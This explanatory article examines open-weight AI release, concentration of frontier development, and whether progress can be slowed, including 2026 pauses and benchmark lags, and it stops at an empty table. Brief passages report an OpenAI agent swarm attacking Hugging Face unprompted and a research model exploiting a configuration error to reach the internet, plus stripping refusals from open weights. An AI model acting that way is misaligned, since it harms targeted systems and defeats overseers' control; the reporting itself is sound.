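# Open release of AI and the concentration of frontier development: can the one be stopped, and is the other a danger?

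## What is open release, and who builds frontier AI?

Open release means publishing AI research papers, code, training data or trained models with no control over who receives them. Some organisations that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) publish much of what they make, while others sell access to it and publish little. People disagree about whether anyone could slow or stop open release, and a common claim is that nobody can stop progress in neural networks. They also disagree about whether it is dangerous for a handful of large firms to hold much of the computing power, data and skilled staff that frontier work needs. Many people who worry about this concentration want more openness as a remedy, but a field with only a few builders is easier to restrain.

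### From data to weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Nobody writes its rules by hand. OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) described the method, deep learning, as designing an architecture that can turn into many different algorithms depending on the data engineers feed it. To train a language model, a developer collects text and runs it through the network one passage at a time to get a prediction of what comes next. The developer then measures the error and shifts every value slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The values after training are called the weights. They contain nearly all of the model's abilities, and the code that runs them is short by comparison.

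Developers then usually train the model further on particular tasks. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI, for example, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by applying a large amount of reinforcement learning to an earlier model, Kimi K3, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

All this takes computing power, or compute. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic steps, and frontier training runs use more than 10^25. A processor that performs 10^15 steps a second would need about three hundred years, so developers run thousands of processors side by side. Running a finished model takes far less compute, though the largest models still need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight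 models* (2026). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which can be copied cheaply onto a single hard disk but doesn't fit in the working memory of an ordinary computer.

A developer can publish the products of this process separately. In early December 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax published a technical report on its new M4 model but had not yet released the weights it promised, and its rival DeepSeek had recently published software for running models on Huawei's chips, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. A month earlier, Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

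| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper or technical report | Learn the method, question the claims, try the ideas in another model | The model itself | MiniMax M4, report published ahead of the weights |
| Code | Run or train models with the same software, and improve it | Weights, or the compute to produce new ones | DeepSeek's DeepInfer, for running models on Huawei chips |
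| Weights | Run the model privately, retrain it, remove its safeguards, pass on copies | Knowledge of what the model learned from | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Training data | Look for bias, and with the code rebuild the model with changes | Compute | OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2 |

Papers may matter most of the four over the long run, though they look the least important. James Landay, director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that nearly every major architectural advance in modern AI, including the transformer behind today's language models, came from published research that others could examine and build on. A ban on publishing weights would still allow people to publish such research.

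### Open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to the developer's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, and a fully open model also comes with its training data, code and method. Companies and newspapers tend to say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are public, as Gu Yekai acknowledges in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026).

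The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, has a stricter test for AI. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make this possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

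The data condition in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lets developers withhold training data they cannot share, but requires them to describe it in detail and share whatever the law allows. Hospitals, for example, cannot hand out patient records, and a law that permits training on a text may forbid passing it on. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components or restrictive licences.

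Kimi K3.1 Pro would fail on its licence alone, because some companies in effect need Moonshot's permission to offer it as a service. Anyone may use, alter and redistribute the model, but a company that offers it to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year has to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

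People disagree about how much it matters when a developer releases a model's weights but not its training data. Landay thinks it matters a great deal, because without the data outsiders cannot study how the training material shaped a model's cultural assumptions, or audit how fairly it represents different populations. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank argues that the dataset behind a large language model is more or less the scrapable internet plus the outputs of other models, and that most users get the savings and the freedom to customise from the weights alone. Which of them is right depends on the purpose. Frank's looser test is the right one for judging who controls the use of a model, because the weights are enough to run it. Landay's test is more useful for judging whether outsiders could build the next model without help from the original firm.

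### Why nobody can call a release back

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight release as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The admission is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, one of the main Chinese publishers of model weights, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

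Weights are a file, so once strangers have downloaded it, deleting the original removes only one copy. The developer can no longer see who is running the model or cut off someone who abuses it, and a corrected version protects only the people who choose to install it. Anyone with the skill can also train away the model's refusals and share the altered file for many others to use. But the very largest models take so much compute and expertise to run and retrain that, according to Tse and colleagues, the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This protection probably won't last, because the file remains available while hardware gets cheaper.

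Any precaution built into the model therefore has to come before the release. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit malicious use. According to company figures reported by Metro Libre, the published version solves 81% of one set of hard security problems, only slightly less than the 90.5% solved by the version without the restriction.

The developer of a closed model can keep it closed or release the weights later. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro only as a service, on 23 October 2026, and published the weights on 4 November. A closed model can also be withdrawn. Earlier in 2026, according to Stanford HAI, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Such an order could not have removed Kimi K3 from the disks of people who had it, though it might have kept American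 cloud companies from hosting it.

### The developers in late 2026

Amazon (2026) compared its open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, with closed models from only two companies, the American firms Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2) and OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra). Moonshot's comparison for K3.1 Pro had also included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual reference points for closed frontier models.

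China supplies most of the strongest open-weight models. Besides Moonshot, its main developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai (the GLM models), Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax. Europe has the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large 4 is among the open-weight models in Amazon's table. In the United States, Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family, and Google publishes Gemma alongside the closed Gemini. Meta still offers Muse Spark Open, although it has retreated from its earlier policy of open release. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the startups Poolside and Reflection, but cautions that investment in open-weight companies is far smaller than in OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese models remain months behind the American ones on general benchmarks, as Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

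Ten years earlier, OpenAI was the champion of openness. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) read this promise as a response to companies that often published their research but ultimately used it to serve their commercial interests, so concern about concentration was there from the start. In its charter, OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Its technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing both competition and safety in a passage reproduced on downes.ca. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said of the earlier openness, "We were wrong," in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a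 high-performing model with a reportedly low cost, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that his company had been "on the wrong side of history", as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the highest priority. Meanwhile, Chinese developers took the lead in open models. By July 2026 their models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, according to Xinhua. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* counted more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen built by outside developers, more than of Meta's and Google's models combined. Downloads and variants measure developers' interest better than they measure daily use.

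### What "stopped" and "concentration" can mean

People who want to stop AI, and people who call it unstoppable, often have different events in mind.

They may mean research, in which case nobody trains more capable networks or looks for better methods, or everyone does so more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a call of this kind when he proposes to "pace" the frontier. But in the passage that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead their authoritarian rivals, chiefly Chinese ones.

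People who talk about stopping open release may mean stopping publication, so that research continues but developers keep the results to themselves, as OpenAI chose to do with GPT-4. Governments could also force them to. Frank fears a licensing regime, which he thinks would in effect close all models, or outright bans on training or deploying open models above some level of capability.

Or they may mean use, where the files stay public but law or pressure keeps people from running them. The American Action Forum lists such measures that the Trump administration has considered against Chinese open models. They include putting the laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, and publicly pressuring companies that use the models.

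The answer can differ from one meaning to the next. Someone may believe that research will continue whatever anyone does and still think that a few governments could halt the publication of frontier weights, because so few organisations can produce them. A ban on use might bind companies with legal departments but have little effect on individuals who have their own copies. The answer also depends on which countries act. Frank objects that foreign open models will remain available whatever the US government does to American developers. This objection is strong against a publication ban in one country but weaker against an agreement that included China.

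"Concentration" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a few firms hold most of the compute, data and talent, or that a few firms make most of the sales or handle most of the use. The second kind depends on which market one measures. Models from Chinese laboratories generated 73% of the tokens (the chunks of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to different models, in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026. But American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter. Both figures are in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, which relays a CNBC report.

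Concentration can also refer to political power, the ability of a few firms, or of the governments that can give them orders, to decide what everyone else may do. Brookings warns of regulatory capture, in which a small group of closed providers shapes the rules to keep newcomers out. Landay worries that a few firms will decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values go into the tools. He says the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag" if "open" means only that the weights can be downloaded.

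Open release can make the market for AI models less concentrated while making the market for computing more so. A free model cuts into the sales of closed ones, but its users still need chips and data centres. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told CNBC that open models may steer work towards their publishers' own cloud services and hardware. Amazon, which rents out computing power, and Nvidia, which sells processors, can give model weights away and earn more from those businesses.

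## Is progress in neural networks unstoppable?

The claim that nobody can stop progress in neural networks is mostly a claim about competition. Few people who make it think that the technology advances by itself. They think that somebody will always be willing and able to take the next step, so it hardly matters who refuses. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The ideas are public.
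2. Many organisations can use them.
3. Each of them gains by going ahead.
4. Nobody can enforce a joint halt.
5. So restraint by one developer changes nothing, except who gets there first.

Geoffrey Hinton's research laid much of the groundwork for today's neural networks. When he left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have.

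In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called progress in AI inexorable but thought people could still influence what developers build first and how it reaches society. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he considered even a substantial slowdown untenable because the recipe for powerful AI was too simple, other companies would replace any that stopped, and authoritarian countries would carry on, since nobody could make them stop. But in September 2026 he called for a slowdown.

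### Public ideas, few builders

The premise that the ideas are public is the hardest to dispute. The foundations are in published papers, and governments have a poor record of containing this kind of knowledge, as the United States found when it restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s. The leading American companies now publish much less than they did, so the newest refinements are less public, but these still leak. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and buy the same specialised datasets months later for far less money. They also pick up ideas from blog posts and ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties.

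Many people understand the published methods, but building a frontier model also takes a great deal of compute. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to an estimate by the think tank IFP that ChinaTalk uses. Everyone else has less. Probably about a dozen developers are within a year of the lead, nearly all of them in these two countries. They are a much smaller group to restrain than everyone who understands the papers.

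The group of organisations able to reach any fixed level of capability grows over time, though. Suppose that better chips and methods cut the cost of reaching some level by two-thirds each year. A training run that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about 12 million in four years, and thousands of organisations could pay for it. A temporary halt needs the consent of a dozen companies or their governments, but making it permanent would mean binding more and more people.

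### What holding back buys

Even if all four premises are true, "changes nothing" is an exaggeration. Suppose a group of developers decides not to build a model with some dangerous capability. The world still gets the capability once an outside developer builds it, or once the group resumes work and builds it, whichever happens first. If the group waits for a time *w* and the first outsider is a time *g* behind, the delay is the smaller of *w* and *g*.

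If a leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival and waits six weeks, it still arrives first, and the capability comes six weeks late. If it waits a year, the rival gets there after four months, so the leader loses its position and the other eight months add no further delay.

Suppose a pact covers every developer within 12 months of the lead. The first outsider is more than 12 months behind, so the pact can delay progress by at least a year if its members keep to it. Adding members lengthens the delay only if they include the closest developer still outside the pact. If ten American companies signed but a Chinese company 7 months behind stayed out, the delay would be at most 7 months.

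According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. That loss was large by industry standards, and the rest of the world could have gained at most four months.

This replacement rule assumes that the outsider's arrival date is fixed, which ChinaTalk gives good reasons to doubt. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding in another's slipstream. IFP estimates that a 16 to 1 advantage in compute should by itself put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then judges, from scarce evidence that includes DeepSeek's own experiments, that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months, which would leave a gap consistent with the observed six or seven months. If the Americans stopped, the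 Chinese would soon have nothing new to copy. The first outsider would then arrive 7 to 14 months later, depending on how much the existing models had already revealed about how to make further progress.

The same figures suggest that partial restraint would shorten a laboratory's lead less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if four doublings are worth 13 months, a laboratory that gave up half its compute would lose a little over 3 months of its lead. This calculation is crude and relies on two uncertain numbers, but it is consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing first place.

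An outsider could also speed up, because some of the researchers and investors who leave a company that stops for good would go to its rivals. The more serious objection is that the outsider may be less careful than the developer it replaces. Stopping would then delay the capability by a few months but leave a less careful developer in control of it, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on how people used the extra time.

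### The GPT-2 test

OpenAI ran something close to an experiment on this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full one because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It planned to release larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

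In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he changed his mind. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication. They had adapted the public code of another model, Grover, and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

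OpenAI waited nine months to release its model, but the first outside team released a comparable one after six, so the delay was six months. It would have been about four if Leahy had released his. His decision not to is evidence that persuasion works on individuals, but another team's release made it irrelevant, an example of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

This story is weak evidence about the frontier today, although people often tell it to show that withholding a model is futile. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP, and a current frontier run takes hundreds of thousands of times as much, which no pair of students can borrow from a cloud company. The replicators also had OpenAI's paper to work from. In 2020 OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and about two years passed before the public could download a model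 of the same size. The feared misuse of GPT-2 did not appear before or after its full release, so we can learn little from the episode about whether a six-month delay is worth having when the danger is real.

### Does every developer gain by going ahead?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputed the whole argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought people who worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly because they pictured a worldwide ban enforced by something like a world government. Many smaller steps would also slow it, such as researchers choosing other projects, funders refusing to pay for the riskiest work, and governments requiring tests that take time.

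In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. Grace answers the premise about incentives by pointing out that this stops being true if the technology may destroy whoever wins. Suppose a developer believes that its rivals' race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that its own entry would raise this to 12% because everyone would cut more corners. It should enter only if the expected gain from winning is greater than 2% of what it would lose in the catastrophe. That loss is so large that staying out can be in the developer's own interest, though a developer that thinks the danger is near zero will still enter.

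Whether a developer gains by going ahead depends on its beliefs about the risk, and evidence can change those beliefs. Grace adds that developers can talk to their rivals, including those in China.

A developer may also believe that its own entry makes the race safer, which is how Anthropic justifies its existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that good practices are possible and its competitors copy them to win staff and customers. He concedes that this works best when the careful company is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race for capability as well as safety, which is not worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Who is right depends on how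 good those practices are, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

How much enforcement a slowdown would need depends largely on what the developers want. If every company wants to race, only compulsion will stop them. If most would prefer a joint slowdown but each fears being the only one to slow, they mainly need a way to check on each other. There are signs of this second situation in 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards. A company can say this insincerely, since favouring a pact that does not exist commits it to nothing.

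### Technologies that people did restrain

Grace also points to valuable technologies that people have slowed or mostly left alone, including human cloning, gene drives, geoengineering and nuclear power. These examples show only that restraint is possible, so the reasons it held in particular cases matter too.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, which spliced genes from one organism into another, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. Laboratories appear to have complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. These required stronger containment for riskier experiments, including the use of bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main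 American funder of such research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. It relaxed them within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened.

The Asilomar pause was short and ended with a way to continue the work. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most of them depended on public money. Frontier AI also has few laboratories, but private investors fund it, so no public funder can set the terms. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock exchange in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

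Human germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, is a harder case for the inevitability argument because the technique is cheap and widely known. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dozens of countries forbid the practice, although there is no worldwide treaty against it. Restraint has held mainly because doctors disapprove, the law punishes individuals, and demand is low, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. But in 2025 American startups began raising money for research on embryo editing. AI, by contrast, has hundreds of millions of customers and faces no comparable taboo.

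Rival states restricted nuclear testing in the middle of an arms race. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The United States stopped all explosive tests in 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996, although that year's treaty banning all tests has never come into force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Seismographs can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, so cheating is risky. The states that stopped had also learned most of what they needed from earlier tests, and they could use computer simulations for much of the rest.

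Restraint sometimes failed where outsiders could not see violations. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then built a huge secret programme to make them.

AI lies somewhere between these cases. A frontier training run needs a large data centre, with many chips and a power supply that outsiders can find. It is much harder for them to tell what the machines are doing, since the same ones can serve customers, test a model for safety or search for a better training method. But the largest difference is in how much is lost by stopping. States that gave up nuclear tests kept their weapons, whereas a company that stops improving its models expects to lose its business, and a government that stops expects to lose a military advantage.

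### The calls and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy has 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories accept half of the inevitability argument, agreeing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools to slow down together do not exist. But they draw the opposite conclusion, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter does not call for a pause. It matters because so many of the people who would take over the work if one company stopped say they want the option to wait.

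Amodei changed his mind on 12 September, and he gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being told to. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models and would not have known what to do with the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

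His two reasons concern the danger and the value of time. Neither shows that rivals have become easier to restrain, and the difficulty of restraining them was his objection in January. He answers that objection with a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that others can trust its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democracies would seek an understanding with China. Meanwhile, they would keep advanced chips from Chinese companies and act against the theft and unauthorised distillation of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. In terms of the replacement rule, the agreements would enlarge the group that waits,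 and the export controls would hold back the first outsider.

Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms and that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Altman's promise is slight evidence that one developer's restraint can affect the others. But it concerns inspection, and nobody had yet agreed to build anything more slowly.

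Soon afterwards, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That autumn, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review of its security earlier in the year, but they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

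Anthropic's pause was longer and narrower. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, so that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay.

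Tech Trenches, a commentator's blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company's products kept arriving on schedule. The blog still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic described a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The pause was probably real, but a competitor deciding whether to match it would have little evidence to rely on.

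In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, modelled how much time such measures would gain. His figures are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Lifland's projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, while other research continues | Anthropic is doing it | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |
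| A new model waits 14 days before it helps to build later ones | Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| The same wait, but for 60–90 days | Amodei proposes it as law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

A six-week pause sets Anthropic back by up to six weeks on one model but delays overall progress by only three days. Its researchers keep using existing models to find better methods, and in Lifland's model those methods drive most of the progress. A waiting period interrupts the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. It applies to every new model, so the delays add up. The figures for both waiting periods assume that developers observe them throughout the acceleration. The figures for the longer one also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers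 every small improvement. Real rules would have gaps. Anthropic's version exempts safety work and lets Anthropic decide what qualifies.

Governments have done less than the companies. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese governments would exchange practices for testing models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also said the two countries would go on competing, and they have not agreed to limit the pace of development. Bessent reported an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle"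 the technology. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### Stopping, slowing and redirecting

No single company or country can stop progress. A joint halt at the frontier is physically possible, because few organisations have the compute and they depend on equipment that is hard to hide. But no government has both the power and the wish to impose one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the American lead allowed. So even an advocate of a pause does not expect one country to sustain it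 alone. It is reasonable to call progress unstoppable given the politics of late 2026, but nothing about neural networks makes it so, and a frightening enough accident could change the politics.

Slowing down is possible, and to a small extent it has happened, so the useful argument is about how much time the world needs. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he puts the American lead over China at no more than 6–12 months in most cases. An American slowdown could therefore reach the lower end of his target only if Chinese developers also slowed, because of an agreement, a lack of chips or a lack of new models to copy. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. If he is right, an American slowdown alone would be far too short, and an agreement with China is necessary.

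Redirecting the work is easiest, because a company can do it without falling behind its competitors. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and UA.News reports that more than a hundred other employees are following. The Asilomar rules also redirected research, towards safer bacteria. The weakness of redirection is that many results advance both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

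Open release makes it harder to slow AI progress. When a developer publishes frontier weights, every outsider with enough hardware can reach that level the same day, however far behind they were. Members of a pact to slow down would have to agree on limits to publishing as well as training, because otherwise one member could end the delay by releasing its weights.

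## How quickly do open models catch up?

When a developer keeps a frontier model closed, the lag is how long the public waits for someone to publish the weights of an equally good model. Measurements from 2026 range from two to eight months, partly because open models differ in quality and partly because researchers measure different things.

### How researchers measure the lag

Measuring the lag between open and closed models requires a common scale. An index provides one by combining results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. A researcher then takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first closed model that scored at least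 as high. The lag is the time between the two release dates.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. If an open model arrives two months behind and its successor takes another three months, the lag grows from two months to five and averages three and a half. A developer announcing a new open model will naturally prefer the release-day figure because it is the lowest.

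Epoch AI averages open models' lag over every day of a period. It found a lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025. For January to late May 2026, it found four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase in the lag means little, because the second period covers only five months and a handful of releases.

Both scores and lags are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times with randomly resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this lenient rule, the average lag for 2026 is four months. When Epoch instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average rises to six months.

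Epoch's data on Kimi K2.6 show why the rule matters so much. Moonshot released the model on 20 April 2026, and its estimated score is 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 the previous November, so on best estimates K2.6 was at least five months behind. But K2.6's uncertainty range, 148 to 159, includes the estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

### Where the scores mislead

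Developers can see public benchmarks and train their models on similar problems, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found signs of this in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares results on a public benchmark of software repairs and a private one, where models rewrite a program in another programming language and hidden tests check the new version. GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark (75% against 81%) and 36 points behind on the private one (42% against 78%). It also did significantly worse on the private one than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's claim.

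The private benchmark may be harder, and hard tests separate strong models better than easy ones. On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so a test that easy could not show a large gap. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) thinks open models can look strong but sometimes can't generalise to new problems. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its own estimate may be too low.

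Epoch also warns about closed models that nobody outside the company can test. The time open models take to catch up is usually measured from when the public gets access to the closed model. For Mythos, which Anthropic held back before its release, that measurement would start four months late.

The lag also depends on the subject. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

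### The lag in cyberattack skills

Governments closely watch how far open models lag in cyberattack skills, because defenders have that long to repair their systems before attackers can run comparable models in private. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag at four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

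AISI first gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking weak encryption, which ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

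AISI has less confidence in the network result because it has only a few such networks. A model that stalls on one may lack hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

Price is another reason to think the open models are closer than they look. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker has a budget in dollars. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help when success depends partly on chance, but not when the model lacks a necessary skill.

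| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
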